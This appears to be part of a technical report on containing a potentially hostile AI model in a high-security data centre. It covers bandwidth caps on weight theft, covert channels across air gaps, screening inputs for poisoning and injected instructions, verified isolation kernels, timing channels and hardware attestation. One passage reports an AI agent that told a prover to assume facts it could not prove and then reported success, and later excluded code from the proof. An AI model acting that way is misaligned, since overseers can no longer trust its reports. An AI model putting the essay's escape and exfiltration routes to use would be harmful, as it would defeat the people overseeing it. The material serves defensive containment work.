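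Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published in 2025, describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing data) that let its security systems block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. The company expected to lower the limits over time. The SL5 cap is meant to work even if nobody notices the theft, though the draft doesn't yet give a figure for it.

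### When the weights are not much larger than the output

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap works only if the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that need to leave. Otherwise, the developer needs other controls. The condition can fail if the outputs are large or if a thief can shrink the weights.

Redwood Research estimated that a developer's best model might generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, and probably at most a few orders of magnitude more. It reasoned that developers commonly train on about 20 tokens per parameter, and that a developer expecting to generate far more text than that would do better to spend more on training a stronger model. The estimate doesn't hold for cheaper models, which developers often use much more heavily.

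The proposal also described a way to shrink the output. An inner data centre runs the strong model, and the inner and outer data centres each hold a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could accept. The weaker model predicts each token, and the inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct those predictions. In the optimistic case, this would compress text 100-fold, to about 0.1 bits per token. The author gave the whole approach about a 25 percent chance of cheaply stopping any theft that doesn't breach the building's physical security, and a 60 percent chance of being useful without such a guarantee.

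A thief can use compression too. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a thief's compressed file only has to be good enough to rebuild the model from later, with some extra training. The file itself doesn't have to run. The method divides the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the closest entry in a shared list, and then does the same with the remaining error.

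The researchers reduced the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell much further, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits, but that model got only a twentieth as much retraining. The 160-fold figure, for a model with 70 billion parameters, is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and nobody tested what the rebuilt model could do. The last column of the table is therefore a warning of what may be possible, while the 16-fold column has some experimental support from a small model.

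The cap protects a smaller model less, even without compression. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 16 gigabytes, which could cross the boundary in 15 days at 100 kbit/s.

The table assumes that the thief has the whole link. Brown and colleagues modelled a thief who instead hides data in the answers that a public service sends to fake accounts. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

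where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives in a day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 fake accounts, hidden data making up one-tenth of the output, and a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. If the service sends only text, extracting the weights takes 6,000 days and the thief has about a 0.2 percent chance of success. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts the time to 188 days and raises the chance to 83 percent. If each user also received half an hour of video a day, the uncompressed weights could leave in about four hours. The detection rate is a guess, but the comparison shows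 that an operator who permits video output gives up most of the protection that the size of the weights provides.

The defender can also reduce s. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In the scheme that Rinberg and colleagues tested, a trusted second machine repeats the computation with the same seed and checks whether the server chose the token it should have. Rounding differences between machines still leave a thief a little room to hide data. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could hide to under 0.5 percent. If a service sends out as much data in a day as its weights contain, theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. But the scheme guards only against a tampered server. If a hostile model running correctly writes a harmful answer, the second machine will produce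 the same answer and approve it.

### What fits under any cap

A bandwidth cap low enough to stop small secrets or programs from getting out would also stop all useful output. At 100 kbit/s, a 256-bit encryption key gets out in less than 3 milliseconds, and a 10-kilobyte program in less than a second. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart noted that the secrets behind a better training method may be only a couple of lines of code, which makes them harder to protect than weights.

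The harm comes from what happens after data crosses the boundary. A stolen key might open a drive that an outsider has already copied. A program could do damage if someone runs it on a connected computer, so operators should keep any code the model writes contained even after it leaves the secure system.

A persuasive message is harder to guard against, because people read the output to act on it. An engineer might read in a 300-word message that an important experiment will fail unless somebody raises the bandwidth limit. The warning might be true, and it contains nothing obvious for a filter to detect.

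Operators can restrict the form of the output. Lampson wanted the customer to dictate what a confined program could put into its legitimate channel. Operators could likewise limit a model to a yes or no, a number within a fixed range, or a proof that a small program checks before anyone reads it. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 20 words of ordinary text. The model loses most of its usefulness for writing or programming, and even a one-bit answer can do harm, such as a false "yes" when the question is whether a design is safe.

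It also helps if the people who read the output have no power to change the boundary. The SL5 draft requires two people to approve critical operations, so persuading one person isn't enough, though two colleagues who have read the same report may both believe it. Thiergart did not expect any technical specification to contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but she argued that strong containment could still allow time to find better solutions.

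### Signals across an air gap

Information can still enter or leave a computer after its network cable is removed. Computers give off radio waves, heat, light and vibration, and a program can vary these to send a signal. *SmartAttack* (2025) lists earlier demonstrations, including one that sent FM radio signals to a nearby mobile phone and another that used a hard drive's indicator light. A third used changes in temperature to pass data in both directions between adjacent computers.

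These channels are often very slow. *SPECTER* (2026) demonstrated one that switches the power to a computer's USB ports on and off. A phone connected to a port could receive 0.2 to 0.25 bits a second by detecting when it was charging, and some other devices could receive up to 1 bit a second. At 1 bit a second, the hypothetical model's weights would take about 250,000 years to send, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. The switching can also produce charging notifications that a person might notice.

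Distance also limited earlier electromagnetic attacks, which according to *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) typically worked over less than 10 metres and needed a bulky, specialised receiver. The paper presents a channel that reaches further, passes through thick concrete walls and works with ordinary receivers for LoRa, a long-range radio system used worldwide. An attacker might therefore not need to bring special equipment near the building.

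Research on air gaps usually assumes that an attacker has already placed malware on the isolated computer. In AI containment, the model is already there. To send data out, it must still control something that emits a signal, such as a USB port, and someone outside must be listening and know the code. Operators can deny the model access to such devices. They can also make listening harder by keeping other electronics away, and the SL5 draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected rooms. A model can also signal by varying how hard its processors work, which is more difficult to stop because the processors' load varies whenever the model runs.

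### Shielding

The draft therefore also requires metal shielding. Thiergart and colleagues write that advanced models could vary electromagnetic emissions to communicate covertly. They want shielding around the protected rooms and a second layer around each rack of servers in a weight enclave that processes the most sensitive models. The shielded racks must reduce signals by 100 decibels (dB) at all frequencies from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power.

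The requirement cites the US National Security Agency's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which applies 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz to the devices that isolate power lines and gives the performance of the enclosure itself in a separate graph. Low-frequency magnetic fields are especially hard to block. For example, ETS-Lindgren's data sheet *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012) gives 100 dB against magnetic fields at 200 kHz, but 56 dB at 10 kHz and only 20 dB at 1 kHz, which lets 1 percent of the power through. Slow changes in a processor's load can produce fields in this low range, so a buyer should ask for the magnetic figures as well as the headline number. The draft lists how much shielding racks need as an open question.

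Ordinary secure-room construction is not a substitute for radio shielding. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, explains that the US rules for rooms holding secret intelligence often rely on the distance between the room and the edge of the site, and that such a room is not secure against radio leaks by itself. The NSA standard requires shielding on all six sides, special doors, and filters where cables and ducts pass through. The contractor that supplies the enclosure must measure the shielding around the doors, ducts and joints while a government representative supervises, and the lowest reading counts as the result for the whole enclosure. A building that needs power and cooling for 10,000 accelerators has many openings for cables and ducts.

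Metal shielding also does nothing about heat and little about sound. The draft adds soundproofing, a general ban on windows, and equipment that hides changes in the power supply. It does not yet specify how to separate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share.

### What comes in

Incoming data is harder to control than outgoing data because limiting its size doesn't help the defender. Training data can run to many terabytes, and the harmful part may be one sentence or a few lines of code, so a size cap strict enough to keep that part out would keep out everything else too.

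The draft requires the staging area for outside data to be physically separate from the internal systems. Detectors there check for poisoned training data, instructions meant to hijack a model, and malicious code. This screening covers text, images, audio, video and configuration files, whatever their intended use. Data that passes can move inside, and data that fails stays in quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The detailed rules require human review only for data the detectors flag or cannot classify, so an attack the detectors miss may never reach a reviewer.

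In the earlier example, 250 of 1 billion documents were poisoned. A detector that catches 99 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean ones would let through only two or three poisoned documents, but it would also flag about 1 million clean ones. Reviewing those at one minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours.

Those assumptions favour the defender. A capable attacker would test the documents against similar detectors first, and if one document got through, most of the others probably would too. Screening also helps less when a single item is enough to do harm. One malicious update could compromise every server that installs it, and one document could contain instructions that the model follows. If the detector is an AI model, the same text might mislead it too. Thiergart and colleagues mention code written to fool AI reviewers.

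Staging still gives operators time to examine data before anything inside depends on it, and it keeps a file that attacks the detector away from the internal network. Operators can strengthen that separation by sending approved data inward over a one-way link. The draft also requires records of which detector version examined which data, so that operators can rescan old data when detectors improve, though a model may already have trained on it by then.

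Software updates pose a different problem, because a valid signature shows who approved an update but not whether it is safe. Operators have less to check if they collect data and software before a project starts and allow very little in afterwards. Redwood Research suggested something similar for people and equipment, which could move freely while the data centre was being built but not after training began. Restricting what comes in further delays security fixes, which usually arrive late behind an air gap anyway.

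## Building the software isolation layer

A bandwidth cap limits how much data leaves the building, but not what the model can do to the server it runs on. A model that took over the server's operating system could switch off the logs, read other programs' keys and attack the equipment that enforces the cap. The software isolation layer has to prevent this. To choose one, operators need to know what the contained program will share with the rest of the machine, since every shared part is a possible way out. They also need to know how much code has to be correct for the isolation to hold.

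### Containers, virtual machines and separation kernels

Containers share the most, because they normally run on the same kernel. A virtual machine gives the program a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. But the hypervisor and its helper programs have to imitate disks, network cards and other devices, and each imitated device has to interpret requests from the contained program.

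Small virtual machines need less of this code because they imitate very few devices. Amazon built one such system, Firecracker, to run many customers' programs on shared servers. In 2020, Amazon's engineers reported that Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with over 1.4 million for QEMU, a widely used program that imitates many kinds of hardware. Both normally run on Linux and use KVM, a part of the Linux kernel with another 120,000 lines.

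A separation kernel divides the machine into partitions that can communicate only through channels listed in the kernel's configuration. seL4 can serve as both a separation kernel and a hypervisor. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that the code that emulates hardware for each virtual machine runs outside the kernel, with restricted permissions. If that code fails, its virtual machine fails, but the other partitions remain separate.

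| Option | Software shared with the rest of the machine | Code that has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The whole operating-system kernel | Linux, at over 20 million lines, though each machine uses only some of them |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | The host's kernel and many imitated devices | Over 1.4 million lines, plus KVM and much of the host's kernel |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | The host's kernel and a few imitated devices | About 50,000 lines, plus KVM and much of the host's kernel |
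| Separation kernel (seL4) | A very small kernel and the listed channels | About 10,000 lines, plus any trusted programs that handle the channels |

Operators can also restrict QEMU and Firecracker themselves, so a flaw in either does not always give the program control of the host. But models have found flaws in virtualisation software, and a larger codebase gives them more to search. All four options also depend on the same processors, memory and firmware.

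### What the seL4 proofs state

The seL4 kernel does little besides running programs, dividing up memory, passing messages and checking permissions. File systems, network software and most drivers run outside it. A program can act on an object the kernel manages only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of rights over it. For example, a program cannot stop another program without a capability for it. This design is close to what James P. Anderson's panel wanted from a reference monitor.

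Formal verification means using a computer to check a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The seL4 project lists several linked proofs:

- The C code behaves only as the kernel's specification allows.
- On some configurations, the compiled machine code does the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- The specification enforces integrity, which means that a program cannot change data without permission, whatever it does.
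- It also enforces confidentiality, which means that a program cannot learn about others without permission. This proof covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing.

An early count by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, found 7,500 lines of verified C and 200,000 lines of proof, about 27 lines of proof per line of code. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the verification alone at about 20 person-years. For CompCert, a verified compiler, it gives 3 person-years and 42,000 lines.

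The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team finished the main proof in 2009. The claim is the project's own, but the code and proofs are public, so anyone who found such an error could disprove it. People have found errors in versions of the kernel that the proofs do not cover, including versions that run on several processor cores and versions that support virtual machines on x64 processors, the type in most servers. A server in the hypothetical building would probably need both features, so its operators could not simply install seL4 and claim that the full proof applies.

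### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out what has to be true for the theorems to apply to a real machine. The processor must work as the model describes, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct. The kernel must also manage the processor's caches properly, since the proofs leave out how they work. Reviewers have examined these parts by hand. According to the project, people have found small errors in every class of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

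The proofs also assume that devices using direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the processor, are either absent or well behaved. Anyone who wants the guarantees to hold must therefore verify the drivers for these devices. Accelerators and fast network cards all use DMA.

A hardware trojan could break the boundary even if the proof is valid, because the proof assumes that the processor behaves as specified. For example, a compromised processor might ignore memory permissions after running a secret sequence of instructions.

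Operators must also configure the kernel correctly. A medium-sized system may contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced permission could connect two partitions. Tools can generate the configuration from a simple diagram and prove that the two match. For the program that sets up the system at start-up, the proof covers a detailed model but not yet the actual code.

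Developers may also expect more of the kernel than anyone has proved. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) gives the example of a program waiting for a message. The reference manual describes in English what the program should find when the call returns, but no existing proof shows that the formal specification matches this description. Sison's group at UNSW Sydney has nearly finished such proofs for a few cases.

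### The HACMS helicopter trial

DARPA, a research agency of the US military, tested this approach in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). It hired a red team, professional hackers who attack a system to test it. In 2013, the red team broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing had designed the software for safety but not security.

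The helicopter had one computer for flying and a mission computer for communicating with the ground and running the camera. All the mission software ran as a single application on Linux, so an attacker who broke into one part could reach the rest. The engineers first put the whole application in a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into partitions with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-control parts in a language that prevents memory errors.

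The developers left the camera software on ordinary Linux and expected it to have flaws, so the mission-control program checked everything it received from the camera's partition. They also left the network code in ordinary C, but an attacker who took it over could only tamper with encrypted messages.

Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team had all the source code and attended design meetings. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt helicopter and failed. The organisers then gave the team full control of the camera's partition, but it could not break out of the partition. In February 2017, the team tried again during a flight with people on board. The attacks, which also included a virus on a USB stick, compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

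The attack from inside the camera's partition is the part of the trial most relevant to containment, because the attackers started with full control of the contained software. The result is good evidence that the design holds against skilled people with a few weeks to work. But a modern model could work faster and run in many copies, and it would need a much wider channel than the camera's to do useful work.

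DARPA describes the attackers as mathematically guaranteed to stay in their partition, but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* states that the tools did not provide an overall proof of security and that the link between the proofs and the whole-system analysis remained informal. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but make the aircraft fail. An AI system's permitted output can likewise look harmless but cause harm.

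### The Guillotine proposal

HACMS adapted ordinary hardware, while *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposed new processors and a hypervisor designed to contain malicious AI. An ordinary processor runs the hypervisor and its guests on the same cores (the units that execute instructions), so each leaves traces in the caches that the other can sometimes measure. In Guillotine, the model's software and the hypervisor run on different cores with separate memory, and no wires connect the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

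The hypervisor's cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory while it is paused, erase hidden state or cut its power. They also prevent the model's cores from creating new machine code. This restriction would be less effective if the model's software included an interpreter, such as Python's, because an interpreter runs new programs by reading them as data.

To use a disk, a network card or an accelerator, the model's software writes a request in a small area of shared memory and alerts a hypervisor core. That core checks the request, operates the device and returns the result. The hardware limits how often the model can send alerts, so alerts cannot overload the hypervisor.

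Before loading a model, a control console would use attestation (a signed statement by hardware about what it is running) to check that the machine is genuine. The console can then switch between six levels of isolation:

- At the standard level, the model can use its approved channels.
- On probation, it has fewer channels or more logging.
- When severed, it has no channels, but its processors stay on for inspection.
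- When offline, all the processors are off and machinery has disconnected the cables.
- Decapitation damages the cables, so somebody has to replace them.
- Immolation destroys the hardware, for instance by fire or flood.

Seven administrators control the console. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, so a model would have to mislead five people to gain more freedom. Only three must agree to tighten it. If the console and the hypervisor lose contact, the machine goes offline.

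Mickens and colleagues present Guillotine as a design, without describing a prototype or measuring its speed. They want the hypervisor to be small and formally verified, but a hypervisor that operates accelerators needs drivers for them, and those drivers are large. Unless designers can confine the driver or replace it with something much simpler, the rule that protects the devices may make the trusted software too big to verify.

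### Capability hardware

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, uses hardware to limit the damage from memory errors. In most programs, a pointer is a number giving a location in memory, and an arithmetic mistake can make it point to the wrong place. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which also record the permitted range of memory and whether the program may read, write or execute it. The processor checks these limits on every access.

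Each capability has a hidden tag that software cannot set directly. If a program overwrites the capability with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag, and the capability can no longer be used. A program can make a narrower capability from one it holds, but not a wider one. Designers can therefore divide a driver or hypervisor into compartments, so that a memory error in one does not expose the others.

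CHERI could help with software that is too big to prove correct. It does not stop a correctly written instruction from carrying out a bad policy, and it works only if its own circuits are correct. Arm has made prototype boards with CHERI, but the processors in ordinary AI servers do not support it. Adopting it would require new hardware and changes to existing software.

### Closing timing channels

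Neither capabilities nor seL4's existing proofs prevent two programs from communicating through timing. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. If one program fills part of the cache, the next program takes longer to fetch its data and can read a delay as a 1 and no delay as a 0. If the system switched programs 1,000 times a second and leaked one bit each time, a 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second.

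Time protection is an operating-system method for stopping this. Where it can, the system gives each program its own part of a cache. Where programs must share, it erases the traces at each switch, then waits until a fixed time before starting the next program. Without the wait, the time spent erasing could itself carry a signal.

Tests completed in 2019 showed that x86 and Arm processors lacked instructions for erasing much of this hidden state, so software could not close every channel. Sison reports that his group and ETH Zürich now have an open RISC-V processor with the missing features. Its new instruction erases all the state on a core and waits for a set time. The processor can also divide its largest cache into shares of different sizes. The group is still working on a proof that seL4 closes these channels on such hardware.

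Operators who cannot get new processors can give the contained model its own server, so that no program with outside access shares its caches. This takes more hardware but requires no proof about caches. The model could still time the containing software's responses to its requests, and someone outside could time the model's answers.

### Accelerator drivers

The HACMS helicopter had nothing comparable to the accelerators in an AI server. Software on the main processor uses a driver to send tasks to the accelerator and allocate its memory, and firmware on the accelerator also does some of this work. The part of Nvidia's driver that runs inside the Linux kernel has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and the kernel's full privileges.

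Drivers are also a common source of flaws. *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2019) cites an automatic analysis of the Linux source code that found many errors, especially in drivers. A flaw in an accelerator driver could let a program take control of the whole operating system, even from inside a container.

One way to reduce the danger is to put the driver inside the virtual machine with the model. An IOMMU, a circuit that limits which parts of memory a device can reach, then confines the accelerator to that virtual machine's memory. A program that takes over the driver gains control of an accelerator it was already using. The trusted part shrinks to the hypervisor, the IOMMU and the accelerator.

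This arrangement is much better than running the driver in the host's kernel, but the accelerator is itself a computer with firmware, and it often has fast links to other accelerators. A program that changed the firmware might affect whoever used the accelerator next. In the hypothetical building, eight accelerators share a server, and a large model may use many servers at once. The links between accelerators can bypass the hypervisor, so their switches and firmware have to enforce the boundary too.

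A model's weights only determine its output, and ordinary software sends the work to the accelerator, so running a model does not automatically give it control of the driver. The risk is greater when the model also writes and runs programs, or can exploit a flaw in the software that handles its output. Operators can run the model's programs on separate machines without accelerators. But a model that does AI research needs accelerators for its experiments, so this separation would prevent some of its most valuable work.

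### Whether the defender wins in the limit

In *flexHEG*, David Dalrymple (2025), an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, argued that in software security, if attackers and defenders both had the greatest possible ability, "the defender just wins". This is because a proof covers every input. A better attacker can search for flaws faster, but that does not help if there are none. He excluded attacks through suppliers, electromagnetic signals and physical access.

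The argument is sound if the program is fixed, the specification is correct and the processor behaves as the proof assumes. In the HACMS trial, the helicopter survived because other parts of the system confined its unverified camera software. That result is narrower than Dalrymple's further claim that HACMS had shown that software systems can be completely free of exploitable bugs.

Errors in specifications are harder to rule out than errors in code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an AI agent that wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote access. The agent swapped two inputs when calculating encryption keys, but every proof succeeded because none covered the order of the inputs. The fault appeared only when the software tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent program. In a containment system, a similar omission might leave open a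 channel that no proof covers.

Hardware models also contain errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified a small kernel against the official formal model of RISC-V processors and found a mistake in that model. The mistake would have let one processor restore memory access that another had just withdrawn. They also ran 77 tests comparing their model of the complete computer with three reference systems and found 35 differences, including mistakes in their descriptions of devices.

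The other main obstacle has been the amount of work required. At seL4's rate of about 20 person-years for 7,500 lines, verifying 20 million lines of Linux would take more than 50,000 person-years. The estimate is crude, since seL4's total included new research and tools, but work on this scale is why engineers verify a small kernel and confine the rest. Dalrymple named verified Nvidia drivers for seL4 as work still to do. His claim therefore describes what a complete proof could achieve, and a facility built in 2026 would still rely on much unproved software.

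### AI-assisted proof by 2026

AI systems have begun to change how much work verification takes. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, presented at a systems conference in 2026, combined a language model with conventional proof tools. The combination proved up to 77.6 percent of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. People had already written and proved these theorems, so the test did not include the difficult job of deciding what to prove.

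Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write most of a collection of security software, about 78,000 lines of code, and prove properties of it. One encryption component took about six hours of human supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer doing similar work. Philipp estimated a 20- to 40-fold saving from this single comparison. For most components, the proofs ruled out crashes and memory errors but did not show that the software computed the right result.

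The most ambitious project is Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof of xv6, a small kernel for teaching operating systems. The two MIT researchers used Anthropic's coding agents and finished in 102 days, including the time to develop their method. The kernel has 6,657 lines of source code, and the whole proof has about 1.6 million. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers.

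They planned the method in detail, designed many of the specifications themselves and sent the agents 6,058 prompts. The agents worked well on individual proofs but sometimes kept returning to the same design problems without solving them. One agent was stuck for two days until other agents reviewed its plans.

The proof covers several things that seL4's proofs assume, including start-up code, assembly code and a disk controller that uses DMA. It also covers eight processor cores running at once. The proof also shows that no program running on the kernel can corrupt the kernel's memory. While working on the proof, the researchers found ten errors in the kernel, one of which could make a processor run instructions left over from an earlier program.

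The xv6 proof shows that a hostile program cannot take over the kernel, but it does not cover leaks of information from one program to another. seL4's confidentiality proof partly covers these leaks. xv6 is also a teaching system, far smaller than an accelerator driver. And the researchers could start from a public formal model of the processor, whereas Nvidia has published no comparable model of its accelerators.

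Repairing proofs quickly may matter as much as writing them quickly. Every change to the kernel's source altered the compiled program and broke many of the proofs. The agents repaired them in a median of 35 minutes over 25 updates. If this holds for larger systems, operators could fix a verified isolation layer without waiting long for experts to prove it again.

### Proof checkers and untrusted authors

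Operators who suspect a model of planting weaknesses might still accept code from it if it also supplies a proof. Finding a proof can require great skill, but checking one is routine. A proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic, and it rejects a false step regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

The proof checker has to be trustworthy, so its designers keep the essential part small. The seL4 project uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof system that is designed this way and also lets a separate small program check the finished proof. Operators could use an isolated machine to run a second checker written by different programmers. They should give it only the finished proof, because some proof systems also run programs that the author includes with the proof.

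People can skip almost all of the nearly 1.3 million lines the agents wrote, but they still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses. For the main xv6 theorem, these come to about 4,600 lines, plus about 21,000 lines for the RISC-V model. That is a lot of technical reading, but two careful reviewers could do it.

A proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich thought they had proved that files survive a power failure, but their theorem assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every failure, so it did not cover damaged files. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the project was complete. They then corrected the theorem, but a dishonest author could leave such a gap on purpose.

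Whoever writes a proof can also avoid the check. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not complete a proof told the prover to assume the missing facts and then reported success. A person caught this by reading the work. After Philipp banned it, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. Some proof systems can list every assumption behind a theorem, which makes hidden assumptions easier to find.

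Operators should therefore write the specification themselves, or get it from someone with no connection to whoever wrote the code. They should also check that the proof covers the program they will run. The xv6 theorem covers the final machine code, so a dishonest compiler could not add anything to that code unnoticed. Philipp's proofs cover the source code and still depend on the compiler. Neither kind of proof covers timing or radio emissions, or shows that the processor is genuine.

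### The computability argument

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues, argues that containment is impossible in principle. The argument uses Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every other program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

Their argument starts from a hypothetical perfect harm detector, which can always tell whether running a program on a given input would harm people. For any harmless program, one could write a new program that runs it and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if the harmless one stops. The detector could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect harm detector can exist.

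Containment does not need such a detector, because operators can verify the isolation layer instead of the program inside it. An operating system can stop any program after ten seconds without knowing whether it would have stopped by itself. Similarly, seL4's integrity theorem holds whatever a program does, so nobody has to predict the program's behaviour. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove a particular fact about a particular kernel.

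The reply is convincing for harm that requires escaping containment, but not for harm through a permitted channel, such as a false answer or a persuasive message. Operators have to judge the output to prevent that kind of harm, and no general method can determine what every program they let out will do.

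## Anchoring trust in processors and accelerators

The proofs of seL4 and xv6 apply to a real server only if it runs the proved code on a processor that behaves as the proofs assume. Firmware runs first and can alter whatever loads after it, so checking the files on the server's disk isn't enough. The operators of the hypothetical building need to know what 1,250 servers and 10,000 accelerators are running. A compromised operating system could misreport this, so the evidence has to come from a part of the machine that software cannot rewrite.

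### One start-up

The root of trust is the component that a machine's other security checks start from and cannot themselves check. It is usually a small circuit inside a chip, with a fixed program and a key. When an operator switches on a server, the checks run roughly as follows:

1. The root of trust checks the manufacturer's signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid.
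2. The firmware checks the bootloader, the program that fetches the operating system, against certificates stored on the main board. If the bootloader has no valid signature, the start-up stops.
3. The bootloader checks the kernel, and the kernel checks the drivers. Each accelerator also checks its own firmware.
4. At each stage, the code already running measures the next piece before handing over control. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the file, and adds it to a record.
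5. The chip signs the record and sends it to a remote verifier, which compares it with the expected values.

Secure boot is the refusal to run unsigned code, and the signed record is the attestation. A common way of keeping the record is

new record = H(old record, H(next piece))

where H is the hash function. Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so code that loads late cannot remove the trace of code that loaded before it. The verifier also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in its signature, which prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.

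The root of trust in NVIDIA's accelerators is on the chip and verifies a key fused into the silicon, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper. The chip runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. NVIDIA's attestation service then checks the accelerator's report together with measurements from the host processor. Operators can withhold the keys that decrypt the model until both match the expected values, so that a server with the wrong software never receives usable weights.

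NVIDIA describes this check as typically happening once, at start-up. If an intruder takes over the server later, the earlier report is still valid. The SL5 draft requires continuous verification of attestations and a log that reveals tampering. Repeating the check helps if the machine restarts with different firmware, but a record of what loaded may not reveal an attack on a program that is already running.

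Old firmware with a known flaw can still have a valid signature. Rollback protection makes the device refuse firmware whose version number is below a minimum kept in secure storage. Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that briefly disturbing a chip's voltage can make unprotected devices accept firmware with an invalid signature.

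### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that shields a program's memory from the rest of the machine. Intel's SGX shields a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP shield a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the protected data before writing it to main memory and stops the hypervisor from reading the unencrypted version. The program's owner can ask for an attestation before sending the program any secrets. The industry calls this use of trusted execution environments confidential computing.

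A trusted execution environment protects a program from the machine it runs on, but containment requires the reverse. Running a hostile model inside one would close none of the model's channels to the outside and would make its memory harder for the operators to inspect. The environment can still keep the weights secret from an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system, and it gives the operators evidence that a server started with the approved isolation layer.

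Most of the work in an AI server happens on accelerators, so the protection has to include them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended the trust boundary from the processor to the accelerator in its Hopper generation. The host needs an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two ways for the protected virtual machine to exchange data with the accelerator. The virtual machine can put encrypted data in ordinary shared memory, called a bounce buffer, and the accelerator then copies and decrypts it. Newer hardware can instead encrypt the connection itself, without a bounce buffer, if the processor, the accelerator and any switch between them all support this.

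An independent analysis, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that NVIDIA's system encrypts bulk data but not always the associated metadata. For example, it encrypts the contents of certain messages between the processor and the accelerator but leaves data about the message queue readable. The analysis describes the system as a major step forward, though its proprietary parts still make it hard to examine.

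### What the SL5 draft requires of accelerators

To keep the weights from a compromised host, Thiergart and colleagues require the accelerator to block the host's access to the relevant memory before decrypting incoming data, and to restore access only after encrypting the results. Accelerators must also verify one another's identity before exchanging data, without relying on the host to confirm it.

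The draft compares existing products with these requirements and finds gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper, memory isolation and code verification depend on the host processor's trusted execution environment. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Super Protocol (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, writes that Hopper leaves the links between accelerators unencrypted when several work together, while Blackwell supports protected groups of up to eight.

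| Requirement in the SL5 draft | Reason | Hopper and Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| A root of trust and identity key of the accelerator's own, in storage the host cannot read | The accelerator can prove its identity without the host | Root of trust on the chip, with a fused key |
| Memory isolation that the accelerator controls | A compromised host cannot read the weights | Blackwell relies on the host processor |
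| Encrypted links between accelerators | Tapping a link reveals nothing readable | Absent from Hopper's multi-accelerator mode; Blackwell supports protected groups |
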